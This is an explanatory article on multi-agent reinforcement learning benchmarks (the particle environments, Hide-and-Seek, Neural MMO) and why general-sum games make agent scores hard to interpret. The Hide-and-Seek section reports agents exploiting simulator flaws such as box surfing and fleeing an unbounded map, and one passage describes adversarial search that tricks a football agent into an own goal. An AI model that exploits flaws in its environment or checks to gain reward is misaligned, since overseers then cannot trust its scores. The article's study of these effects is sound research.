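# Multi-agent game environments that mix cooperation and competition, and why general-sum games are hard to evaluate

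## What these games are and what evaluating an agent in them means

Multi-agent game environments are simulated worlds in which several learning programs, called agents, act at the same time, each with its own score. Researchers use these environments to train agents and compare the algorithms behind them. Well-known examples are the Multi-Agent Particle Environments (MPE), a set of small two-dimensional worlds; Hide-and-Seek, a physics simulation built at OpenAI; Neural MMO, which places a large population of agents on one map; and PettingZoo, a library that gives many different games a common software interface. Many of these games mix cooperation with competition, which makes it hard to say which of two players is better.

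Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Evaluating a single agent is straightforward in principle, since one can run the trained agent many times, average its total reward and prefer the agent with the higher average, but this method fails when other agents share the environment.

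### The Markov game

The usual model for several agents is the Markov game. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as the "stochastic game", a name game theorists still prefer, as the blog post *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* points out. A Markov game has a set of players, a set of states, and a set of actions and a reward function for each player. At every step, all players choose their actions at once. The current state and the joint action (everyone's choices) determine the probability of each possible next state, and each player $i$ receives a reward from its own function $R_i$.

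In most simulated worlds, players do not see the whole state. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses partially observable Markov games, in which each player gets a private observation containing only some information about the state. An agent in Hide-and-Seek, for example, receives no data about objects behind a wall or outside a 135-degree cone in front of it. Memory helps, but a player's next action depends on what that player has seen, which other players cannot fully recover by remembering their own observations.

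A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed so far. It may be random, giving each action a probability. The return is the total reward an agent collects in an episode, usually with later rewards counted for less:

$$G_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_{i,t}$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is player $i$'s reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The formula looks the same as in the single-agent case, but player $i$'s expected return now depends on every player's policy, because the other players' actions affect both the state and player $i$'s reward.

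Training requires opponents and partners, and the common way to get them is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), which introduced Hide-and-Seek, used self-play because it provides a natural curriculum in which the opponents improve as the agent does. In the paper's reported experiments, hiders and seekers shared the same policy parameters, but each agent observed and acted separately.

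### Payoff classes and the two meanings of "mixed"

Researchers classify games by how the players' reward functions relate. In a fully cooperative game, all players have the same reward function, so $R_i = R_j$ for every pair. In a zero-sum game, the rewards add up to zero at every step, which with two players means $R_1 = -R_2$. A general-sum game has no restriction on its reward functions. Formally, this class includes the other two, but researchers mostly use the term for games that are neither.

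The class describes a particular game and its rewards, and a platform may contain games of several classes. Papers label platforms inconsistently. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) lists the particle environments among the cooperative benchmarks, while *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) groups them with those that feature both cooperation and competition.

The term "mixed" is even looser. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the theory by Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), uses "mixed setting" both for self-interested players whose rewards may conflict and for two opposed teams whose members cooperate. These two situations make it hard to score an agent in different ways.

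Hide-and-Seek is a team game. At each step after the preparation phase, every hider gets +1 if all hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and every seeker gets the opposite. Agents cooperate within their team, but the two teams have no reason to cooperate with each other. The benchmark *VS-Bench* (2025) nevertheless has a definition of mixed-motive games that can include this one. It requires that, in some state and for some joint action, two players' rewards differ and the sum of all rewards is not zero. Three hiders against one seeker meet that condition, since their rewards add up to +2 or −2. But dividing each agent's reward by the size of its team makes the sum zero without changing anyone's preferences. The real departure from zero-sum is a penalty of 10 for an agent that strays too far from the play area, because no opponent gains what that agent loses. This penalty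 should matter little once agents have learned to stay inside.

A team game can be nearly a two-player zero-sum game, with each team as one player. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) makes this precise by replacing each team with a single coordinator who chooses for all its members. When choosing for one member, the coordinator must forget what only another member has seen, because the real teammates cannot talk during play. With this restriction, the merged game is a two-player zero-sum game.

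The match is close but not perfect, and an example from the same paper shows where it fails. One player learns a random bit and publicly announces a bit. Her teammate and an opponent then both guess the original bit, and the team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent wrong. Suppose the teammates flip a coin together beforehand and agree that she will tell the truth on heads and lie on tails. Her teammate can then always decode the message, the opponent learns nothing from it, and the team wins half the time. If the teammates can only randomise separately, they can guarantee a win only one time in four.

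However, if the opponent has to commit to a guessing rule first, the team can again win at least half the time, even without the shared coin. The order of commitment therefore matters here, whereas the minimax theorem shows that it doesn't in ordinary two-player zero-sum games. Much of the theory of competitive play relies on that theorem, and *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes that team games have no such theorem. Independent teammates are not quite equivalent to one player, though a team that can prepare its randomness in advance comes close.

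In mixed-motive games, the same two players have some interests in common and others in conflict, and no way of grouping players into sides removes that tension. Pant and Yu take their examples from business, where two firms may work together to enlarge a market and compete over how to divide it. The balance can lie anywhere between pure cooperation and pure competition. Theory gives a clear goal at both extremes. A team should find the best joint policy, and a player facing a pure opponent should find the policy that holds up best against the worst opponent. Neither goal applies to the games in between.

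### Best response, Nash equilibrium and the stag hunt

In game theory, a best response is the policy that earns a player the most when the other players' policies are fixed. If those policies stay fixed, the other players are just part of the environment, and finding a best response is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. During training, the other agents are usually learning too, so the best response changes as their policies change.

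A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Write $V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for player $i$'s expected return when it uses policy $\pi_i$ and the others use $\pi_{-i}$. The policies $\pi^*$ form a Nash equilibrium if

$$V_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*)$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$. The condition only concerns players who switch alone. Two teammates in a team game may be at a Nash equilibrium and still do better by switching together.

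The stag hunt is about the smallest game in which these definitions are useful. It comes from a passage in Rousseau in which hunters must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, but any one of them could run off after a passing hare. In the two-player version, each hunter chooses stag or hare without knowing the other's choice. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) gives the payoffs below, with the row hunter's payoff listed first in each cell.

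| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 3 to a hunter whatever the other does. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter if both hunt it, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. The game is general-sum because the two hunters' payoffs are neither always equal nor always opposite. It is a mild case because neither hunter gains from the other's failure, and each only has to decide whether to rely on the other to hunt the stag.

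In the table, a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other player does, while a player who hunts stag gets 4 if the other also hunts stag and 0 if the other hunts hare. The best response is therefore to hunt whatever the other player hunts. This gives two equilibria in which nobody randomises, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare.

### What a score measures

Whether an agent that always hunts stag is better than one that always hunts hare depends entirely on the partner. With a partner who hunts stag nine times in ten, the stag hunter averages 3.6 and the hare hunter gets 3. With a partner who hunts stag half the time, the stag hunter averages 2 and the hare hunter still gets 3. A report that the stag hunter scored 3.6 is therefore incomplete unless it also describes the partner.

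This also holds in purely competitive games. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a two-player zero-sum game that alternates between two simple guessing games, with a discount factor of 0.9. In both guessing games, one player picks its first action 80 per cent of the time and its opponent does so 25 per cent of the time, which gives the first player a return of 6.71. The most that player could guarantee against any opponent is 4.74, so the higher return comes from the opponent's weak play. Against an opponent that best-responds to it, the same 80 per cent policy would return about −1.26. A self-play return depends on both policies and may reveal very little about either. In a symmetric zero-sum game it reveals nothing, because a beginner and a master both average zero against copies of themselves.

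In cooperative games too, an agent's score can depend on its partner. Garrido-Merchán imagines two agents that score 1 if they send the same symbol and 0 if they do not. The agents learn to always send 0 in one training run and always send 1 in another. Both pairs score perfectly, but an agent from one run paired with an agent from the other always scores 0.

A good score can hide weaknesses in larger systems too. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a search for game situations that expose flaws in TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. In one, an attacker runs slowly past three TiZero defenders and scores. In another, TiZero is tricked into shooting into its own goal. An average score over ordinary matches could easily hide both flaws.

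The goal often stated in research papers, that "each agent maximises its own return", is therefore not yet a well-posed problem. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* makes this objection and recommends stating the goal over all the policies together, for instance as finding a set in which each policy is a best response to the others, which is the Nash condition. Zhang and colleagues describe an alternative that focuses on one agent: fix a class of other players in advance and look for the agent that does best among them. An agent that hunts stag can pass the first test, because everyone hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and fail the second if the players in the fixed class hunt hare. The first test suits someone who wants to know whether a group of agents has settled into stable behaviour, and the second suits someone about to release a single agent among strangers.

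In two-player zero-sum games, researchers broadly agree that the goal is a policy no opponent can exploit. Li and colleagues chose two-player fighting games for their FightLadder test bed partly for this reason. They write that in general-sum games with many players, "even the optimal solution concepts remain elusive". Their examples of environments that mix cooperation and competition include MPE, Hide-and-Seek, Neural MMO and PettingZoo. Several of these platforms also contain fully competitive games, but Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that the platforms lacked carefully designed evaluation tools and an extensive set of reference algorithms for competitive play.

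## Small-team worlds: the particle environments and Hide-and-Seek

In MPE and Hide-and-Seek, a few agents move around a simulated physical space, usually as two opposed sides. OpenAI researchers and their collaborators published MPE in 2017 and Hide-and-Seek in 2019, mainly to show what agents could learn. They had no agreed way to score the results. For MPE, they played a new algorithm against an older one. For Hide-and-Seek, they tracked how the agents behaved and then gave the agents separate tests.

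### The particle worlds

An MPE world is a flat plane with circular agents and landmarks. Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel first built MPE to study how agents develop a language, and Lowe and colleagues added scenarios with opposed sides. At each step an agent can push itself in one of four directions or do nothing, and its previous velocity shrinks by a quarter. Some agents can also broadcast a message. According to the Farama Foundation's *MPE* page, which documents the current version, everything starts at random coordinates between −1 and 1, so two objects are typically one or two units apart. An episode lasts 25 steps by default.

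The rest depends on the scenario. Lowe and colleagues used six.

| Scenario | Players | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative communication | A speaker and a listener | The listener must reach a landmark of a certain colour, but only the speaker knows the colour |
| Cooperative navigation | Several agents | Cover all the landmarks without colliding |
| Keep-away | Agents against adversaries | Agents head for a target landmark, and adversaries who don't know which one it is try to push them away |
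| Physical deception | Several agents against one adversary | Agents must reach a target landmark without showing the adversary which one it is |
| Predator-prey | Slow predators against faster prey | Predators try to touch the prey, with large obstacles in the way |
| Covert communication | Alice and Bob against Eve | Alice sends Bob a message on an open channel, using a secret key that Eve lacks |

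Later papers mostly use the scenario names from the code: Spread for cooperative navigation, Adversary for physical deception and Tag for predator-prey. The code also has a scenario called World, a version of Tag with food for the prey and forests to hide in.

### Physical deception is not quite zero-sum

The archived code repository for OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment* (MPE) marks five scenarios as competitive. *VS-Bench* lists MPE among its competitive games, which it defines as zero-sum. The Farama Foundation is more careful, noting that rewards in these scenarios oppose each other "though not always in a perfectly zero-sum manner".

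Physical deception is a good case to check by hand. Write $d_{\text{adv}}$ for the adversary's distance from the target and $d_{\min}$ for the distance of the nearest good agent. The maintained reward code, in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_adversary.simple_adversary*, gives each good agent and the adversary these rewards at every step:

$$r_{\text{good}} = d_{\text{adv}} - d_{\min}, \qquad r_{\text{adv}} = -d_{\text{adv}}$$

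Suppose there are two good agents, the nearest of which is 0.2 from the target, and the adversary is 1.0 from the target. Each good agent gets 0.8 and the adversary gets −1.0, so the rewards add up to 0.6. For any two good agents and one adversary, the sum is $d_{\text{adv}} - 2d_{\min}$, which is zero only when the adversary is twice as far from the target as the nearest good agent.

Part of this comes from counting the same team reward twice. But the game is still not zero-sum after dividing each good agent's reward by two, the step that makes Hide-and-Seek's visibility reward zero-sum. The rewards in the example then sum to 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and in general they sum to $-d_{\min}$. If a good agent moves closer to the target while the adversary stays where it is, the good side gains and the adversary loses nothing.

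This departs mildly from a zero-sum game. Agents in this scenario pass through each other, so the adversary cannot push anyone off the target and can affect $d_{\min}$ only if the good agents react to its movements. If they ignored it, adding $d_{\min}$ to the adversary's reward would make the game between the two sides zero-sum without changing the adversary's best response.

The original code departs further, because its adversary's reward is $-d_{\text{adv}}^2$. An adversary can average a distance of 0.5 from the target by always staying 0.5 away, or by being at the target half the time and 1.0 away the other half. The good agents are indifferent between the two because the average distance is the same. The adversary prefers the first, where its average reward is −0.25 rather than −0.5. Returns from the two versions of the code are therefore not comparable. OpenAI recommends the maintained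 version except for comparisons with results from the old one.

In the other adversarial scenarios, adding the two sides' rewards leaves different remainders. In the original keep-away code, the agent receives the negative of its distance from the target, and the adversary receives the agent's distance minus its own. These rewards add up to the negative of the adversary's distance. In covert communication, Alice and Bob each receive Eve's error minus Bob's error, while Eve receives the negative of her own error. If Alice and Bob count as one player, the remainder is the negative of Bob's error.

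Predator-prey comes closest to zero-sum. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_tag.simple_tag*, every predator gets +10 when any predator touches the prey, and the prey gets −10. With three predators, each touch adds 20 to the total reward, which is why Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, classify the scenario as general-sum. Dividing the predators' rewards by three removes that surplus, but the game is still not exactly zero-sum, because the prey also receives a penalty that stops it from simply running away, and no predator gains from that penalty. The penalty starts when either of the prey's coordinates passes 0.9, reaches 1 at a coordinate of 1.0, and then grows exponentially up to 10.

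### MADDPG

Lowe and colleagues used these scenarios to test their algorithm, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG). It extends DDPG, a single-agent method that trains two neural networks together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates their return. Training shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimated returns.

When several DDPG agents learn at the same time, each faces partners and opponents whose behavior keeps changing. DDPG learns from stored past experience, which goes out of date because an action that worked against an opponent's earlier policy may fail against its current one.

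Lowe and colleagues use a small calculation to show how weak the learning signal can get with many agents. Suppose $N$ agents each choose between two actions at random, and they earn a reward only if all of them choose the first action. They learn nothing from a single try unless they earn the reward, which happens with probability $0.5^N$, or about one try in a thousand with ten agents.

MADDPG deals with this by giving each agent's critic the actions of all the agents:

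$$Q_i(x, a_1, \ldots, a_N)$$

Here $x$ is information about the state, such as everyone's observations combined. Once the critic has all the actions, the probability of the next state no longer depends on the policies that produced them, so old experience still describes the world correctly. Training moves the critic's estimate towards the target

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(x', a_1', \ldots, a_N')$$

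where $Q_i'$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, and $a_1', \ldots, a_N'$ are the actions that similar copies of the agents' policies would choose in the next state. The critic's estimate therefore still has to follow the other agents as they change, but it can do so with the right information.

The critics are used only during training, and afterwards each actor chooses actions from its own observations. Each agent has a separate critic trained on its own reward, so the same method works for teammates and opponents.

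### Scoring MADDPG against DDPG

Cooperative communication has no opponent, so it is fairly simple to score. After 25,000 episodes, MADDPG's listener reached the correct landmark 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 32.0 per cent for DDPG and less for four other single-agent methods. Listeners trained with the single-agent methods typically learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks.

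Lowe and colleagues trained both sides with each algorithm in the adversarial scenarios, then played every combination. The table shows results for predator-prey with three predators and physical deception with two good agents. "Team" means the predators or the good agents, and "opponent" means the prey or the adversary.

| Team | Opponent | Touches per episode, prey 30% faster | Touches per episode, prey 100% faster | Good agents reach target | Adversary reaches target |
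|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 11.0 | 0.202 | 94.4% | 39.2% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 16.1 | 0.405 | 92.2% | 16.4% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 10.3 | 0.298 | 68.9% | 59.0% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 9.4 | 0.321 | 74.7% | 38.6% |

In the predator-prey comparison that the paper's main text highlights, MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times. This shows that MADDPG beat DDPG, but not which side improved, because both the predators and the prey changed.

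The full table shows that MADDPG's advantage depended on the opponent. Against DDPG prey, MADDPG predators made 16.1 touches, compared with 9.4 for DDPG predators. Against MADDPG prey, the difference almost disappeared, with 11.0 touches for MADDPG predators and 10.3 for DDPG predators. MADDPG training helped the prey a lot against MADDPG predators, but against DDPG predators, MADDPG prey did slightly worse than DDPG prey.

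With much faster prey, the ranking of the predators depended on the opponent. MADDPG predators did better than DDPG predators against DDPG prey but worse against MADDPG prey, so a test against only DDPG prey would have missed the reversal. The reversal may be noise, because touches were rare in that version and Lowe and colleagues ran only three random seeds for predator-prey.

The physical deception results have a similar problem. Good agents trained with MADDPG reached the target 92.2 per cent of the time against a DDPG adversary, which reached it only 16.4 per cent of the time. An adversary that went to one of the two landmarks at random should reach the target about half the time, so the DDPG adversary's low score is probably due more to its own weakness than to the good agents' skill at deception. A MADDPG adversary reached the target 39.2 per cent of the time against the same kind of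 good agents, which is also worse than random guessing.

Beating one weak opponent shows that a new method is better than an old one in that pairing, but not how close the new policy is to the best possible play or how much an opponent trained specifically against it could gain. Lowe and colleagues write that agents in competitive settings can overfit to their competitors and may then fail when those competitors change strategy.

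They addressed this by training each agent as an ensemble, a small set of policies, and picking one at random for each episode. Every agent then has to play against several versions of its opponents. In physical deception, an ensemble adversary stayed at the target for an average of 5.55 frames against single-policy good agents, compared with 4.25 for a single-policy adversary. Ensembles also did better in keep-away and predator-prey. The single policies therefore had weaknesses that the matches against DDPG did not measure, although an ensemble is not a worst-case opponent either.

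In 2021, Lee and colleagues tested more algorithms on predator-prey. MADDPG performed similarly to DQN, a standard single-agent method, with slightly better predators and slightly worse prey. MAPPO, a multi-agent version of the PPO algorithm, produced much more successful predators. Its rewards rose and fell as the predators learned to trap the prey and the prey learned to dodge. The comparison used default settings, which may have suited some algorithms better than others.

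Lee and colleagues also scored predator-prey only by training curves, in which each prey faces the predators it trained with. DQN's prey had the highest score, and they conclude that it had learned to dodge well. But DQN's predators had not learned to work together, so the prey may have scored well just because its opponents were weak. Matches between prey from one algorithm and predators from another could settle this. Lee and colleagues ran such matches for the Atari game Pong, but not for predator-prey.

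### Hide-and-Seek and its six strategies

Hide-and-Seek is a richer game than the particle environments, but its reward is simpler. It runs in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each episode has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. An agent can move, grab a nearby object in front of it, and lock an object so that only the agent's team can unlock it.

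An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 40 per cent, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and everyone's reward is zero. After that, the hiders earn reward while all of them are out of sight, and the seekers earn reward while they can see any hider. Baker and colleagues found that agents learned to use boxes and ramps, in six stages, even though the reward does not depend on these objects.

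| Stage | What the agents learn | Episodes before it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From early in training |
| Fort building | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls of the shelter | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
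| Box surfing | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | After box surfing |

Each stage gives the other side a new problem to solve, a process Baker and colleagues call an autocurriculum. They expected ramp defence to be the last stage and were surprised by box surfing. Box surfing works because an agent can apply a force to itself even when it isn't touching the ground, so if it grabs the box underneath it, the box moves too.

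The agents also learned to divide work within a team. While defending against box surfing, teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

In a separate measurement of how much training was needed, the default model took 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion frames, to reach ramp defence. That took 34 hours on a large distributed system. The model had only 1.6 million parameters, but each update used a batch of 64,000 short pieces of experience. Runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. As in MADDPG, the critic used in training had more information than the actors. When Baker and colleagues restricted the critic to what the agents could see, the agents never got past ramp use with the same amount of computing.

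Variety in the environment also affected how many stages emerged. With random walls, even games with one hider and one seeker went through all six stages. Without walls, games with larger teams reached four stages and one-on-one games reached only two. In some of these simpler games, the hiders ran away carrying boxes as shields.

Some of the progress depended on flaws in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 paper that retells the episode, describes early builds in which the playing area had no boundary, so agents could run away forever. Baker and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the area, but they also list box surfing among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment. The last two of the six stages are therefore an exploit and the defence against it. This makes the number of stages a rough measure of skill, since some may exist only because of how the simulator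 handles forces.

Baker and colleagues also tried versions with different rewards. In one, hiders could earn extra reward by eating food while they were all out of sight, and they learned to build their forts around it. Seekers did not lose what the hiders gained from the food, so this version was further from zero-sum. In another, seekers collected food and hiders had to protect it. The hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and box them in, although Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort around the food.

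### Why reward was not enough

Baker and colleagues call reward "an insufficient evaluation metric in multi-agent settings" because a flat reward curve may mean that both teams are improving at the same rate or that both have stopped improving. Reward can also fall after a team learns something useful. The hiders' average reward kept falling after they discovered surf defence, probably because teams of one or two hiders often had too little time to lock every box.

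Rating systems such as Elo and TrueSkill, which estimate skill from match results, can show whether an agent is better than its earlier versions. But Baker and colleagues point out that a higher rating does not show whether the agent has learned something new or has only improved at something it could already do. A seeker's rating might rise because it has learned to use ramps or because it runs more efficiently.

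They therefore tracked how far agents moved boxes and ramps, and how many they locked. These statistics match several of the stages well. When agents build forts, for instance, they lock more boxes in the preparation phase. But someone has to choose the statistics for each game, and they can be ambiguous. The total distance a box has moved, for example, does not show where it went.

Their main proposal was to test the agents on other tasks. They took agents trained in Hide-and-Seek, replaced the final layer of their networks and trained them further on five tests in the same physical world. They compared these agents with agents trained from scratch and agents pretrained with count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited.

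| Test | Task | Result for Hide-and-Seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes disappear behind walls and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based pretraining |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover the right order in which to lock four boxes | Slightly better than both |
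| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as training from scratch, but slower learning |

The Hide-and-Seek agents did better on three of the five tests, by small margins. Most results come from three random seeds, though construction from blueprint used six. In object counting, the agents' original networks stayed fixed and only a new output layer was trained.

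The shelter result is the most surprising, since hiders are known for building shelters. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were too entangled with everything else they had learned to be easy to reuse. This explanation fits another experiment, in which they tested agents from each of the six stages. Agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the building tasks as agents from later stages. Memory did improve, with agents from the last stage scoring 20 per cent higher on lock and return than agents from the first. First-stage agents were clearly the best at object counting.

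These five tests have no opponents or teammates, so they measure what an agent can do with objects and remember about a room, rather than how well it plays a match. An agent could do well on all five and still be easy to find, and a very good hider could do badly on them if the tricks it learned work only in Hide-and-Seek.

### How researchers use the two environments now

MPE is still in regular use. OpenAI no longer maintains the original, and the Farama Foundation moved its version from PettingZoo into a separate package, MPE2. The Farama Foundation's current *Simple Adversary* page describes options that let each agent observe only its nearest neighbours or landmarks. According to the page, these options may make physical deception unsolvable, because good agents might not see all the landmarks they need to cover.

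*JaxMARL* (2023) reimplemented MPE to run on graphics processors, which makes training much faster. It describes MPE and SMAC, a set of cooperative StarCraft battles, as the two most used environments in the field. It also warns that researchers have no standard set of tasks within either one, which can bias comparisons.

This is still a problem in papers from 2026. *MASTARS* (2026) calls MPE a standard benchmark and uses Tag, Spread and World. *QSIM* (2026) uses Adversary and Tag to test "mixed cooperative-competitive dynamics". *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) uses Tag, Spread and Adversary to compare methods without a shared critic. All three use Tag, but its setup varies between papers. *QSIM* uses three predators, while *MAGIC* (2026) uses five and trains every method on the team's total return.

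Some papers remove the competition by fixing the prey's behaviour. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026), six predators learn to chase two scripted prey. At each step, a prey moves towards whichever of 100 possible positions is farthest from its nearest predator. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) first trains two predators and a prey together, then freezes the prey and lets only the predators learn. The game is then fully cooperative, so a higher return means better play. But the score applies only to play against that prey, and the predators may learn its habits rather than how to hunt in general.

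*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) uses a more demanding test. It trains 30 agents with each of two methods and pairs all 60 with one another as chasers, then repeats the evaluation with a runner that was not part of training. This tests whether a chaser can work with partners it did not train with, which an average from its own training run would not measure.

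Researchers also still compare new methods with MADDPG. Lowe and colleagues noted that the input to each critic grows with the number of agents, and suggested a critic that considers only agents in a certain neighbourhood. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) develops a version of this kind and compares it with MADDPG in Tag, Spread and Adversary, using more agents than usual.

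*VS-Bench* uses MPE to test general-purpose models that take in images and text. On its scale for MPE, random play scores 0 and a strong reference agent scores 100. The best of the fifteen models tested, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, scored 39.4. The models were good at reading the screen, and the best identified 98.9 per cent of the elements correctly. They were much worse at predicting another agent's next move, where the best accuracy was 35.8 per cent, against 19.5 per cent for random guessing. *VS-Bench* thus measures how well a model sees the game separately from how well it understands the other players, which is not possible from the return alone. The models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

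Researchers have rebuilt Hide-and-Seek less often, mostly to test whether the same strategies appear again. *SRL* (2023), which describes a system for training on more than ten thousand processor cores, reports that the first four stages appeared again, up to ramp defence. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, let the agents fly and again saw running and chasing, then fort building. They say that poor documentation generally makes strategies in reinforcement learning hard to reproduce.

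In *AgentGarten* (2026), one hider and one seeker play in a variant of the physics world. Both are pretrained agents that can reason about what happened and revise their behaviour. They see only first-person images from a neural renderer, whereas the 2019 agents received the positions of objects as numbers. Like the 2019 agents, they learned to use objects as tools and to counter each other's strategies, and in one example a seeker carries a ramp over a wall. *AgentGarten* compares these results with the roughly 25 million and 100 million episodes that shelters and ramps took in 2019. It notes that the figures do not give a direct ratio of learning efficiency, because pretrained agents start with a great deal of knowledge from elsewhere, while the 2019 agents learned everything from playing the game.

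## Neural MMO: scoring agents in a large population

Neural MMO takes its name and many rules from massively multiplayer online games, in which hundreds or thousands of people share one persistent world. In Neural MMO, 128 or more agents may search one map for the same food. Each agent's score depends on all the others, whereas in MPE and Hide-and-Seek a researcher can usually replace one side and leave the other unchanged. Joseph Suarez started the project at OpenAI and continued it at MIT. He and his colleagues have scored agents by average lifetime, in tournaments, in public competitions and on lists of fixed tasks.

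### The rules of the 2019 version

*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes a world of square tiles. A program generates each map from random noise, so agents can train on many maps instead of memorising one. Agents can walk on grass and forest but not on water or stone, and lava kills them. They enter at random points along the edge of the map, one per time step, until the population reaches a cap. Each agent sees the 15-by-15 square of tiles around it, and at every step it can move one tile and make one attack.

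An agent starts with 32 food, 32 water and 10 health, and loses one food and one water at each step. Without food it loses one health per step, and without water it loses another, so an agent that does nothing dies after about 37 steps. Standing next to a water tile restores 5 water, and the water never runs out. Entering a forest tile gives 5 food but strips the tile, which then has a 2.5 per cent chance of growing back at each step. A tile takes 40 steps on average to regrow, and an agent uses 40 food in that time, so an agent that lives only by foraging needs about eight forest tiles. A lone agent can easily find that many, but food runs short on a crowded map.

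Agents can also take food from each other, using three kinds of attack.

| Attack | Damage | Reach in tiles | Other effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 10 | 1 | None |
| Range | 2 | 2 | None |
| Mage | 1 | 3 | Freezes the target for two steps |

Each point of damage moves one food and one water from the target to the attacker. A melee attack kills a healthy agent outright, so the first to strike wins. New agents are immune for 15 steps, which stops others from waiting at the edge to kill them as they arrive.

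An agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive, with no bonus for kills. The total reward at each step is the number of living agents, which depends on how the agents act. If two agents meet where there is enough food for both and leave each other alone, each gets 1 per step. If one kills the other, the killer still gets 1 per step and the victim gets nothing more, so the killing lowers the total reward without benefiting the killer. But when food is scarce, killing a neighbour may lengthen the killer's life. The game is mixed-motive because agents share an interest in avoiding fights but compete for food. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), a newer benchmark in which a few agents work together, also describes Neural MMO as general-sum.

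### Skills, trade, teams and tasks

The next versions made the world richer. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Neural MMO v1.3*, added skills that improve with use. An agent that forages a lot learns to gather and carry more, and one that fights a lot hits more often. They also changed the reward to −1 at death and 0 at every other step. This looks like a different goal, but discounting makes it nearly the same one. For an agent that lives $L$ steps, the old return is

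$$1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{L-1} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(-\gamma^{L}\right)$$

If the penalty arrives at step $L$, the term in brackets is the new return. The old return is then a constant plus a positive multiple of the new one, so both rank policies the same way if the discount factor is the same. However, the experiments lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, which makes agents give less weight to distant rewards.

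Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, added computer-controlled characters that drop armour when an agent defeats them, and maps with room for 1,024 agents. They also trained 128 agents in teams of four, with each team sharing its reward, and the agents learned to split into pairs and fight other pairs. The researchers had to disable attacks on teammates and give agents extra reward for attacking others to get this behaviour. Version 1.6, from 2022, added professions, a market where any agent can buy and sell items, and a fog that closes in on the centre of the map.

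*Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) kept these mechanics and added a task system. A user can write a condition on almost anything in the game, such as an agent's position or a team's equipment, and assign it to an agent or a team as a task. The condition returns a number from 0 to 1 for how close it is to being met, so an agent can earn some reward for partial progress. One example task requires a certain number of teammates to own a hat, a top, a bottom, a weapon and ammunition, all of a given level. Gathering these can require several minutes of game time and several professions.

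### Why a long life is not a good score

In 2019, Suarez and colleagues rejected average lifetime, the obvious score when the reward is survival, because it "is not comparable across experiments". The size and skill of the population determine the difficulty, so an agent that lives 200 steps among 15 weak foragers may be worse than one that lives 100 steps among 127 good ones.

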